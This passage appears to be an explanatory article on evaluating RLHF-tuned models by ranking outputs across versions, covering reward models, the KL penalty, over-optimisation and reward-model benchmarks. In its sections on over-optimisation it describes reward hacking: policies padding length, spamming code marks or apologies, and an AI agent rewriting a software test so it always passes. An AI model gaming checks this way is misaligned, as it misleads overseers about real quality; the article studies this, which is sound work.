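# Evaluating RLHF-tuned language models by ranking their outputs against those of other versions

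## What does it mean to compare versions of a fine-tuned model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its outputs. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. RLHF adjusts a model that can already write so that people like its writing better. Training raises a score from a second model that imitates human judgement, but that score can rise without the outputs getting any better. Developers therefore test for improvement by giving two or more versions of the model the same prompts and asking people, or another language model, which output is best.

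### How RLHF makes a new version

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a standard recipe, which OpenAI used to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions better. GPT-3 had learned to continue text from the internet, which is a different task from doing what a user asks.

The team began with supervised fine-tuning. About 40 contractors, known as labellers, wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts. A model trained this way follows instructions passably and serves as the starting point for the next stage.

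Next, labellers ranked between four and nine outputs for the same prompt from best to worst. A ranking of four outputs yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, so the 33,000 prompts in this stage produced a much larger number of pairwise judgements. Lambert and three co-authors explain in Hugging Face's introduction *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)* (2022) that marks out of ten are noisy because people differ in their values and in how they use a scale. A harsh marker and a generous one can still agree on which of two answers is better.

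The team used these judgements to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number. They did this mainly because reinforcement learning requires scores for a great many new outputs, and people are too slow and too expensive to provide them after every training step.

The last stage is reinforcement learning. The language model being trained is now called the "policy", a rule that assigns probabilities to outputs given a prompt. It produces an output, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (proximal policy optimization, or PPO, for InstructGPT) makes high-scoring outputs more likely. OpenAI's 31,000 prompts for this stage had no human labels. People had shaped the reward model, but nobody reviewed the outputs the policy was learning from. A team can repeat the process by collecting new comparisons on the current policy and training a new reward model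 on them, though most of InstructGPT's comparison data came from the supervised models.

Some newer training gets its reward from an automatic check, such as whether an answer is correct, instead of from a reward model. The loop is otherwise the same, according to *Lecture 10* on the website of Nathan Lambert's RLHF textbook.

### What a reward score predicts

A reward score has no unit and no natural zero. Its meaning lies in the difference between two scores for the same prompt, which the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model for rating competitors from the results of their contests, converts into a probability:

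P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of outputs A and B. Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, another AI company, used this form of the formula in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). If A scores 1 point higher than B, the chance that a person will prefer A is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 2 gives 88%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

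Adding five points to every score would leave these predictions unchanged, so developers fix the zero by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged 0. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), which trained models to summarise Reddit posts, did the same with the human-written summaries in its dataset. A reward of 2.3 on its own is close to meaningless, and so is a comparison between scores from two separately trained reward models.

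The formula also supplies the rule for training the reward model. For each pair, the training program works out the probability that the current scores gave to the choice the person actually made, and takes the negative logarithm:

loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average of this loss. If the model scored the output that the person preferred 1 point higher than the other, the loss is 0.31. If it scored that output 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31, and if it scored it 3 points lower, the loss is 3.05, so the loss is largest for confident mistakes. Stiennon and colleagues applied the loss to pairs of summaries, and Ouyang and colleagues averaged it over all the pairs in a ranking. In *Using LLaMA models with TRL*, Hugging Face's guide to its training library, the loss is one line of code.

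During reinforcement learning the policy usually receives something less than the raw score:

total reward = r − β log(π / π_start)

In this expression, π is the probability that the policy gives to the output, π_start is the probability that the starting model gives to it, and β sets the strength of the deduction. If the policy has become a thousand times more likely than the starting model to produce some output, the log ratio is 6.9 (the natural logarithm of 1,000), so with β at 0.02 the policy loses 0.14 points. The deduction is called the "KL penalty" because the log ratio, averaged over the policy's own outputs, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model.

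Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on. Its effect varies widely. Bai and colleagues set the coefficient at 0.001, and the KL divergence typically stayed below 100, so the deduction was typically less than a tenth of a point, and they suspected that the penalty was unnecessary.

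### Over-optimisation is not overfitting

Training raises a proxy reward, a score that stands in for how good people would find the output, because nobody can compute that directly. Over-optimisation is training past the point where true quality starts to fall even though the proxy reward keeps rising. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of models that learn to write long, confident answers that score well but help no more than before.

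Beeching, Belkada and colleagues (2023) describe a cruder case in *StackLLaMA*, a Hugging Face tutorial on applying RLHF to Meta's LLaMA model with questions and answers from Stack Exchange. Their reward model had learned that answers with code blocks tend to rank higher. In some runs the reward suddenly jumped, and the outputs were mostly the punctuation that opens a code block, repeated. This happened fairly rarely, and they expected the KL penalty to counteract it in general.

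Overfitting is different from over-optimisation, and the usual test for it can miss over-optimisation completely. A model overfits when it does well on its training examples and worse on new ones, by the same measure. Developers detect this by testing the model on examples they held back from training. But an over-optimised policy may score just as highly on new prompts as it did in training, because it has learned a general way to earn a high score. Lambert attributes over-optimisation to a measure that was slightly wrong from the start, rather than a failure to generalise.

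A reward model can overfit the comparisons it is trained on, and a policy may then exploit the resulting errors. OpenAI's reward model overfit within a single pass over the data when the team shuffled all the pairs together.

Overfitting does not always make people like a model's outputs less. InstructGPT's supervised models began to overfit after one pass through the demonstrations, as measured by how well they predicted held-out answers, but further passes raised both their reward scores and people's ratings. Ouyang and colleagues trained the models for sixteen passes.

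### Versions and win rates

A version here is any model that can sensibly be compared with another. The most natural comparison for a newly trained policy is with its starting model, since this shows what reinforcement learning added. Comparing checkpoints, which are copies of the policy saved during one training run, shows how quality changed. Bai and colleagues recommended having crowdworkers compare several checkpoints, including the first.

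Models from alternative training runs also count as versions. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT with and without some of GPT-3's original training text. Including this text greatly reduced the performance drops that RLHF had caused on some standard benchmarks, but it barely changed labellers' preferences. Finally, a model can be compared with its earlier releases. Anthropic's team retrained its models roughly weekly for about five weeks and often deployed several to crowdworkers at once, partly to see which did better.

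The usual summary of such a comparison is the win rate, the share of output pairs in which judges prefer one version's output to the other's. A tie usually counts as half a win, so two equally good versions should each score near 50%.

A win rate depends on both models being compared, so it means little unless the opponent is specified. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, but they preferred it to a supervised fine-tuned model of that size 73% of the time. Developers testing many versions often compare each one with a fixed opponent, or anchor. OpenAI chose that supervised model as its anchor because it performed near the middle of the versions tested.

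The anchor need not be a model at all. Stiennon and colleagues measured everything against human-written summaries, which their smaller RLHF policy beat 61% of the time. A model ten times its size, with supervised training only, managed 43%. (Win rates can also go into a rating on a common scale, such as the Elo scores that chess players use.)

*StackLLaMA* presents this kind of test as the step after training. Beeching and colleagues advised that, for any real use, developers must compare the finished model with others, which they can do by "ranking generations of different model versions", much as the tutorial's reward model data was built. The tutorial took its training preferences from votes that Stack Exchange users had already cast on one another's answers. No such votes exist for text that a new policy has just produced, so someone has to judge it afresh. These new judgements are valuable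 because the policy has had no chance to train on them.

Suppose two versions of a model are compared on a request for a short, polite email asking a landlord why the rent is going up. The starting model asks the question in three sentences. A late checkpoint writes an email three times as long, with a paragraph on tenancy law and an offer of further tips. The reward model gives the first email 0.4 and the second 1.4, which predicts a 73% chance that a person will prefer the second. A labeller who doesn't know which version wrote which email picks the first.

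One verdict like this is weak evidence, since its predicted probability was 27%, so the tester repeats the comparison on 200 prompts. If the checkpoint's reward is about 1 point higher on every prompt, people should prefer its output about 146 times. But suppose they prefer it 96 times, prefer the starting model's output 94 times and call the other 10 pairs equal. Counting each tie as half a win, the checkpoint's win rate is (96 + 5)/200, or 50.5%, so training has raised the reward by a full point with almost no improvement that people notice.

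The predicted win rate depends on how the lead varies across prompts, as well as on its average. A lead of 0 on half the prompts and 2 on the other half also averages 1, but the predicted win rate is 69%, not 73%. To check the reward model's prediction, a tester should therefore apply the formula to each prompt and then average the resulting probabilities.

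## Why does a higher reward score not show that the model is better?

In the landlord example, the checkpoint's reward rose by a full point, but people noticed almost no improvement. Developers still often read a rising score as progress. Lambert and Calandra, in *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023), trace this to common practice in reinforcement learning, where engineers take an increasing reward to mean an improving model. That is reasonable in a video game, where the score is the goal. In RLHF, the score is a prediction of what people would prefer, and they put the best accuracy of such predictions on held-out comparisons at 60–75%.

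Errors at that rate do more harm because training pushes the model toward outputs that score highly, and an output can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it.

### Scores from different reward models

Every reward model has its own arbitrary zero, so a developer can't directly compare scores from two of them. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the arbitrary zero doesn't harm the policy, because a reward model that is wrong only by a constant still ranks outputs perfectly.

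In best-of-n sampling, which some papers call rejection sampling, a model writes n outputs for one prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Adding the same positive constant to every score raises the scores but doesn't change which output the user gets.

To compare reward models, researchers can give their scores a shared zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, shifted every reward model's scores so that the starting policy averaged 0. They also rescaled the scores, because a reward model can be too confident and spread its scores too widely.

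The same problem arises whenever the reward model changes during training. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tests R2M, a method that keeps updating the reward model as the policy changes. Reward rose higher with R2M than with a frozen reward model, but part of R2M's training deliberately widens the gaps between scores, and Huang and colleagues suspect that this is why its rewards are higher. Comparing outputs gives better evidence for the method. On AlpacaEval 2, which reports win rates, a LLaMA 3 model trained with R2M reached 38.2%, against 30.2% for the same training with a frozen reward model.

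### Training moves outputs away from the reward model's data

When one frozen reward model scores two checkpoints, any constant offset in its scores cancels out of the comparison. The difference in their scores is only as reliable as the reward model's scoring of the checkpoints' outputs. The reward model learned from text that earlier models wrote, but reinforcement learning keeps changing what the policy writes.

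Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, measured how much this matters. They trained a model to predict the next token in the reward model's training data. They then called an output "supported" if every token in it was one that could plausibly have come next in that data, and "unsupported" if even one token was not. (In theory an unsupported token has a probability of zero. Their training method used a cut-off of 0.0001.)

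They collected the outputs that a policy produced during training and paired each with the starting model's output for the same prompt. A larger reward model supplied the correct answer for each pair, and the team counted how often the smaller reward model used in training agreed. They did this for three training runs with different random seeds:

| Run | Accuracy on supported outputs | Accuracy on unsupported outputs | Difference (points) |
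|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.91% | 58.10% | 17.8 |
| 2 | 71.56% | 62.25% | 9.3 |
| 3 | 74.81% | 59.01% | 15.8 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. On supported outputs, the reward model did about as well as on its ordinary test set, so a developer who checked only the test set would have had no warning. The share of unsupported outputs also grew during training, so the reward model became less reliable as its scores rose.

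The size of the effect is uncertain because the gap in one run was nearly twice the gap in another. The test also measures agreement between two reward models, and Dai and colleagues note that human preferences vary more than a model's. Length may also contribute, since a single implausible token makes an output unsupported and a long output has more chances to contain one.

In 2022 Bai and colleagues found a similar drift. They split their human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one reward model and scored its outputs with both. The two scores agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other. Some of the policy's apparent progress therefore came from errors specific to the reward model it was trained against. This test can reveal over-optimisation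 but can't rule it out, because it misses errors that both reward models share.

Some of the same team's early policies were like this. They answered any remotely sensitive question with the same exaggerated response, such as advising users to seek therapy whenever they expressed displeasure. On prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, one such policy's average score was near the top of the range in the training data, but on ordinary requests for help it was well inside the range. The team concluded that they had over-optimised for harmlessness while training too little for helpfulness.

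### Better outputs are harder to tell apart

A reward model can also become less accurate as outputs improve, even when they resemble its training data. Bai and colleagues tested their final reward model on comparisons from three successively better sources. Its accuracy was 74% on outputs from their original model, 70% on outputs selected by best-of-n sampling (usually with n = 16), and 67% on outputs from their RLHF models. Unfamiliar outputs can't fully explain this drop, because the reward model had trained on comparisons from all three sources.

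They suggest three reasons for such a decline. Judging between two sophisticated answers may take more ability than spotting a bad one. Very good answers are also rare in the training data, and they tend to be close in quality, which makes the choice between them less predictable.

The whole decline could come from the outputs being closer in quality. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if the better output in each pair leads by 1.05 points, people choose it 74% of the time, so even a perfect reward model would predict their choices only 74% of the time. If the lead shrinks to 0.7 points, the best possible accuracy is 67%. The decline that Bai and colleagues measured therefore doesn't show that the reward model got worse, but it does mean that each prediction carries less information. For this reason, they expected diminishing returns from further training.

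Huang and colleagues saw a late stage of this in 2026. Their training method generates several outputs for a prompt and reinforces those that score above the others. As training went on, the outputs became more alike, and the reward model often gave them nearly identical scores. The researchers point out that when the noise in the scores is larger than the real differences in quality, training may reinforce some outputs more or less at random.

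### Reward models give points for surface features

Some of a reward model's errors follow a pattern, and patterns are what a policy can learn. Length is the best-known example. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of the field, explain that people find complex answers hard to evaluate and may take length as a sign of thoroughness. A reward model trained on their choices picks up the association. The survey cites work by Singhal and colleagues, who found that outputs grew steadily longer during training and that length accounted for a large portion of the measured gains. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, outputs under ordinary PPO approached the maximum length that the model could generate. (Judge models have a taste for length as well, which matters when they do the ranking.)

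Length and quality may be correlated in the reward model's training data, because answers that contain more information are often longer. But a policy can lengthen its answers without adding information, and the reward model was trained on few examples of that.

Other features work the same way, including the markdown formatting and emojis that Huang and colleagues list and the repeated code marks in *StackLLaMA*. Huang and colleagues also report that, in their own work, a reward model learned to give high scores to outputs containing apologies. The policy produced more and more such outputs until training collapsed.

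Reward models can also favor a confident tone over accuracy. Bai and colleagues tested theirs on two human-written answers to a question about how American presidential elections work. One answer admitted to not knowing and suggested a web search. The other gave a fluent explanation with wrong figures, including a total of 270 electors. There are 538, and 270 is the number needed to win. The reward models scored the fluent answer much higher. They had trained only on text from language models, so the unfamiliar human writing may have contributed to this result.

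*Better Call Reward* (2026) isolates the effect of surface features in an experiment on legal reasoning. The proxy reward measured features of legal writing such as citations and legalese, while a separate true reward tracked whether the answers were correct. Over roughly 15,000 reward calculations, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7. In the second half of training it averaged 1.02, while the true reward averaged 0.03. The policy had learned to imitate legal writing without getting better at legal reasoning. Few developers would deliberately choose such a crude reward, but the result shows that a score can rise for a long time without the model improving.

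### Gao and colleagues' experiment

Goodhart's law covers all these cases: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law doesn't specify how much training is too much, which Gao and colleagues set out to measure in 2022.

Using people to measure quality at many points in many training runs would have required an enormous number of judgements, so the team used a reward model instead. This "gold" model was OpenAI's 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, and the team treated its scores as the true measure of quality. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model.) The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The team set aside 10% of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models, which ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

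They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked the proxy and gold rewards. With both methods, the proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell.

One prompt in the best-of-n sampling experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 candidates, the proxy chose "A sponge", which it scored at 0.23 and the gold model scored at 0.48. From 100, it chose a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, which the proxy scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. From 30,000, it chose an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55. The gold model is itself only a reward model, and here it scored a worse answer above the right one. Results for single prompts are erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

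### Where the gold reward peaks

Gao and colleagues found two short formulas that describe the average gold reward. Both use a distance d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. For small changes to a policy, KL grows roughly with the square of the change, so its square root behaves more like an ordinary distance.

For best-of-n sampling:

R = d(α − βd)

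For reinforcement learning:

R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gold reward, measured from a starting value of 0, and log is the natural logarithm. The researchers estimate the positive constants α and β from data, separately for each method. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold reward rises, and β sets how strongly it bends back down. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

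The gold reward peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n sampling, the slope is α − 2βd, which gives:

d = α/(2β)

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β. Setting this to zero gives log d = α/β − 1, and therefore:

d = exp(α/β − 1)

Here is an example for reinforcement learning with invented constants, α = 0.5 and β = 0.2. The peak is at d = exp(1.5), or about 4.48, which is a KL divergence of 20.1. Suppose also that the proxy reward rises by 0.5 for each unit of d. (Real proxy rewards rise only roughly in a straight line, and Gao and colleagues could not find a formula that fitted them well.)

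| Distance d | KL divergence | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| 4.48 | 20.1 | 2.24 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 64 | 4.00 | 0.67 |
| 12.18 | 148.4 | 6.09 | 0.00 |

The proxy reward predicts that the checkpoint at d = 8 will win 85% of comparisons with the one at the peak, while the gold reward predicts 44%. Both figures assume that the score gap between the two checkpoints is the same on every prompt and that both scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula. By d = 12.18 the policy is no better than when training began, although its proxy reward is higher than at any earlier point.

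In best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence for n candidates is log n − (n − 1)/n. With invented constants α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the gold reward peaks at d = 2.5, or a KL divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to about 1,400 candidates. Increasing n to 60,000 would lower the gold reward only from 0.63 to 0.58, because the KL divergence grows slowly with n.

Formulas chosen to fit a set of curves can fail on new data, so the best evidence for the best-of-n law is a prediction made in advance. The team chose the law after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, then ran the experiment with up to 60,000, and the law fit the new results well.

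They also varied the size of the proxy, the number of comparisons it was trained on and the size of the policy. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold reward fell more slowly. Training on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference, while training on 8,000 different ones helped substantially. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

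KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold reward, so at a KL of 10, gold reward might be well past its peak for one method and well short of it for the other.

### Noise can't explain the decline

The simplest account of a flawed reward model is that its score equals true quality plus random noise. Choosing the highest score then partly means choosing the luckiest noise, so quality improves by less than the score suggests. Gao and colleagues worked out how much less. If true quality X and noise Z are independent and both follow a normal distribution, the expected true quality of an output with a given proxy score is:

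average quality + (proxy score − average proxy score) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

Var(X) is the variance of true quality, a measure of how much it differs between outputs, and Var(Z) is the variance of the noise. If the two are equal, the fraction is one half, and an output that scores 2 points above average is on average 1 point better. Progress slows as outputs become more alike and good ones become harder to tell apart. If Var(X) is only a quarter of Var(Z), the fraction falls to 0.2, and an output with that score is on average only 0.4 points better.

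However, the fraction is always positive, so with this kind of noise a higher proxy score always means higher expected quality, even if the gain is tiny. The gold reward would flatten but never fall. It did fall, so either the noise was of a different kind or something else was happening.

Gao and colleagues think the main cause was that the policy moved beyond the proxy's training data. Suppose longer answers are always better within that data. The proxy learns to score longer answers higher, and it keeps doing so even when they become too long for readers. Further training then makes the answers worse while their scores rise. On this view, β mostly measures how badly the proxy fails on unfamiliar outputs, which would explain why β shrinks as the proxy gets larger. Dai and colleagues' accuracy figures fit this explanation but don't test it directly.

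A feature can also mislead without causing a decline. If informative answers happen to be long, padding an uninformative answer raises its score without changing its quality. Gao and colleagues expected this to look much like noise in their data. The legal experiment, where the true reward stayed flat, fits that pattern.

They also warned that their laws might not hold for a policy that could deliberately manipulate its reward, which they thought the models of 2022 were too weak to do. Wang and colleagues' 2026 survey describes how an AI agent can rewrite a software test so that it always passes. There is no reason to expect a smooth curve fitted to GPT-3 to predict when a model will start doing this.

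### What the KL penalty does

The KL penalty discourages the policy from moving away from its starting point, but it did not solve this problem in Gao and colleagues' experiments. It acted like early stopping, which means ending a training run before it goes too far. Runs with a stronger penalty settled at a smaller KL divergence, but at any given divergence, the gold reward was the same with the penalty as without it. The proxy reward was higher with the penalty, so the gap between the two rewards widened.

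They cautioned that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training. PPO also limits how far the policy can move in each update, even with no KL penalty, and the team did not know why this seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty. Their finding is a reason to doubt that the penalty repairs a faulty reward, but the penalty may still be useful, and stopping early is valuable to a developer who can't see the gold reward.

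With newer models, Dai and colleagues found that a KL penalty kept the gold reward rising only while the policy stayed fairly close to its starting point. Their method, which penalises tokens that the reward model's training data doesn't support, avoided over-optimisation at larger KL divergences. This suggests that distance from the starting model is only a rough guide to over-optimisation. A policy can move far from that model and still write text similar to the reward model's training data, while even a small move can produce text unlike it.

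Another option is to keep collecting comparisons on the current policy and retraining the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by splitting a total distance d into k equal rounds, each with a new reward model:

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

In the invented example, a single round to d = 8 gives a gold reward of 0.67. Four rounds of distance 2 would each give 0.72, for a total of 2.89, because every round stays on the steep early part of the curve. That total is surely too high, because it assumes that α and β are the same in every round and that the distances add up, and the team expected the formula to fail once the rounds became short enough. Wang and colleagues cite later work by Wolf and colleagues, who found that retraining slows over-optimisation but that the gains shrink with each round.

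### Does the pattern persist in newer work?

Over-optimisation has persisted through several changes of method. Dai and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment with a gold model built on Llama 3, and ordinary PPO still over-optimised against proxies of three sizes. Over-optimisation also occurred with most of the remedies they tried, including averaging several reward models and penalising disagreement between them.

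The problem also occurs without a reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), citing Rafailov and colleagues (2024), notes the same rise and fall in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. According to Wang and colleagues, the decline can begin before DPO has gone through its data once. They also discuss reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a score. These do better on validation tests than reward models that answer immediately, but the advantage shrinks, and often reverses, when a policy trains against them.

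The exact shape of the curve is less certain. Drawing on research by Khalaf and colleagues (2025), Wang and colleagues call over-optimisation "a structural guarantee" and say that a rise followed by a decline is inevitable for a broad class of methods like best-of-n sampling. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* draws a more cautious conclusion from the same research: depending on the conditions, true quality can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The cautious reading is better, since a proxy that is wrong only by a constant never causes a decline. The outcome depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the outputs that training makes more common.

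Developers can't safely use the proxy reward to decide when to stop training, even if they know its value when the gold reward peaked in an earlier run. Dai and colleagues tested this approach by running PPO several times, noting the proxy reward at which the gold reward began to fall in each run, and taking the lowest of those values as a limit. They then trained a new policy to hold its proxy reward at that limit. The proxy reward stayed close to the limit, but the gold reward kept changing.

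## Could a better test of the reward model replace the comparison?

A developer might reply that these failures only show that the reward models were poor. If teams tested reward models thoroughly and trained only against the best, perhaps they could trust a rising score and skip comparing versions. The saving would be large. The direct way to judge a reward model is to train a policy against it and see whether people like the result. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls this method the gold standard but prohibitively expensive. Testing the reward model alone requires only a set of outputs of known quality.

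### How developers test reward models

The usual test of a reward model is accuracy on held-out pairs, meaning how often it gives the higher score to the output already known to be better. A best-of-n test measures the quality of the output the reward model picks from n candidates. If the prompts are maths problems or coding tasks, a program can check whether the chosen answer is correct, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's taste.

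*RewardBench* (2024) introduced the first toolkit for benchmarking reward models, with a public leaderboard. It measures accuracy on 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, covering ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. Some of the pairs contrast working code with buggy code.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder. Most of its 1,865 prompts come with one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. The prompts test factual accuracy, maths, safety, staying on topic and obeying exact instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". Another set of prompts has several right answers. If the prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, a good reward model should score "red" and "green" about equally, and both above any wrong answer. Reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the original benchmark.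 The best one averaged 84% but scored only 66% on exact instructions.

### Preference Proxy Evaluations

A high score on such a benchmark is useful only if it predicts that training with the reward model will produce a good policy. Frick and colleagues tested this in 2024 by building a benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, and checking it against a training experiment.

Half of the benchmark measures agreement with people. It uses 16,038 votes on answers from 20 language models. The votes come from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors enter a prompt and pick the better of two anonymous models' answers. The other half measures correctness, using 2,555 prompts from established tests of maths, coding, science, general knowledge and instruction following. Each prompt has 32 answers from a single model, some right and some wrong.

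The team chose nine popular reward models that did well on RewardBench. They used each one to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, with DPO, which trains directly on preference pairs. Llama generated 16 outputs for each of 8,000 prompts. The output the reward model ranked highest became the preferred output, and one from a randomly chosen place in its ranking became the rejected output. The nine training runs were otherwise identical, so any real difference between the resulting policies came from the reward models.

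The team then entered the nine policies in Chatbot Arena for six days, along with three unmodified Llama models. Visitors cast 12,190 votes without knowing which model was which. The team converted the votes into Elo scores, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

The best policy scored 1216 and the worst 1172, a gap that corresponds to an expected win rate of only 56%. The starting model scored 1178. Four of the nine policies scored slightly lower, though those differences are within the margin of error. Larger reward models did not always produce better policies. A reward model with 7 billion parameters produced a policy that scored 1204, while the 20-billion-parameter model from the same family produced one that scored 1173.

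Frick and colleagues could now see which of their 12 metrics predicted the human ranking:

| Metric | What it measures | Link to the human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| **Human preference** | | |
| Accuracy | Agreement with voters on single pairs | Strongest |
| Row-wise Pearson correlation | Match between predicted and real win rates | Some |
| Separability | How clearly the reward model tells the 20 models apart | Some |
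| Confidence agreement | Whether its clear verdicts on models match the voters' | Some |
| Brier score | Whether its confidence is justified | Weaker than accuracy |
| Spearman and Kendall correlations (two metrics) | Whether it puts the 20 models in the right order | Almost none |
| **Correctness** | | |
| Accuracy | Preference for a right answer over a wrong one | Good |
| Area under the ROC curve | How well scores separate right answers from wrong ones | Good |
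| Best score, final score and error (three metrics) | Quality of the pick from up to 32 answers | Weaker |

A reward model could therefore rank 20 existing models correctly and still be a poor guide for training a new one. Agreement on single pairs predicted the outcome of training better, perhaps because DPO also uses the reward model one pair at a time. Scoring each reward model by its worst categories of prompt predicted the outcome better than averaging over all categories. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit any category where the reward model is weak.

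Overall, the benchmark's scores had a correlation of 0.77 with the Elo scores, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Elo scores. But all nine reward models were among the top scorers on RewardBench, so this result gives little evidence about whether RewardBench can identify bad ones.

The figure of 0.77 is also uncertain because it comes from only nine reward models. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and even that doesn't account for the team's freedom to pick the best of many metrics after seeing the results.

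Frick and colleagues needed a head-to-head ranking of trained policies to find out which tests of a reward model were worth running. Their most successful metric was also based on head-to-head votes. The benchmark can spare other developers some comparisons, but the evidence that it works comes from the comparison Frick and colleagues ran.

### Choosing outputs is easier to predict than training

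DPO is a relatively easy case for a reward model, because the policy learns from a fixed set of outputs that the starting model generated. Reinforcement learning keeps producing new outputs, and Frick and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to it.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, examined both best-of-n sampling and PPO. They trained ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels flipped, then used each in turn as the gold model for judging the other nine. More accurate reward models generally gave better results, but the link was weaker for PPO. Reward models of similar accuracy also over-optimised differently. With one gold model, the gold reward hardly fell as n increased in best-of-n sampling, while with another it fell for nearly every proxy.

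Malik and colleagues found a wider gap between benchmark scores and policy quality in 2025. Their benchmark predicted best-of-16 results well across 113 reward models. But when they ran PPO with 17 reward models, those scoring from 50% to 68% on the benchmark produced about equally good policies, and some of the highest scorers produced much worse ones. The main cause was that the reward model and the policy had started from different models. Training the two on different kinds of prompts also hurt. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy a top reward model's training recipe instead of downloading the model.

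Narrower tests can predict results better. *ToolRM* (2025) tested 11 reward models on whether language models call software tools correctly, and the scores predicted best-of-32 results on similar tasks. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* found a strong link between policy results and a maths benchmark that compares one correct solution with many wrong ones, but only a weak link for RewardBench. But *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, predicted results better than two rival benchmarks but still poorly.

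Two other studies looked only at training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) trained four language models against 13 reward models. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing an output.

The table gives the correlation between test scores and results. The studies measure quality in different ways and use two kinds of correlation, so small differences between rows mean little.

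| Study | Best-of-n | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Frick and colleagues | Not measured | 0.77 (DPO) |
| Wen and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Malik and colleagues | 0.87 | Low |
| *ToolRM* | 0.84 | Not measured |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Shang and colleagues | Not measured | Below 0.4, sometimes negative |
| Lai and colleagues | Not measured | 0.22 to 0.38 |

The pattern makes sense because best-of-n sampling leaves the language model unchanged, so the reward model only has to rank the kind of output that model already writes. In training, the reward model's scores also change what the policy writes next.

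### How an accurate reward model can train a policy slowly

A reward model's accuracy depends only on which output it scores higher, but reinforcement learning also depends on how much higher. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a perfectly accurate reward model can be nearly useless within a normal training budget if its scores for different outputs are too close together.

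In a simplified policy where each output has its own adjustable parameter, and leaving aside the KL penalty, training pushes an output up or down by:

push = probability of the output × (its score − the policy's average score)

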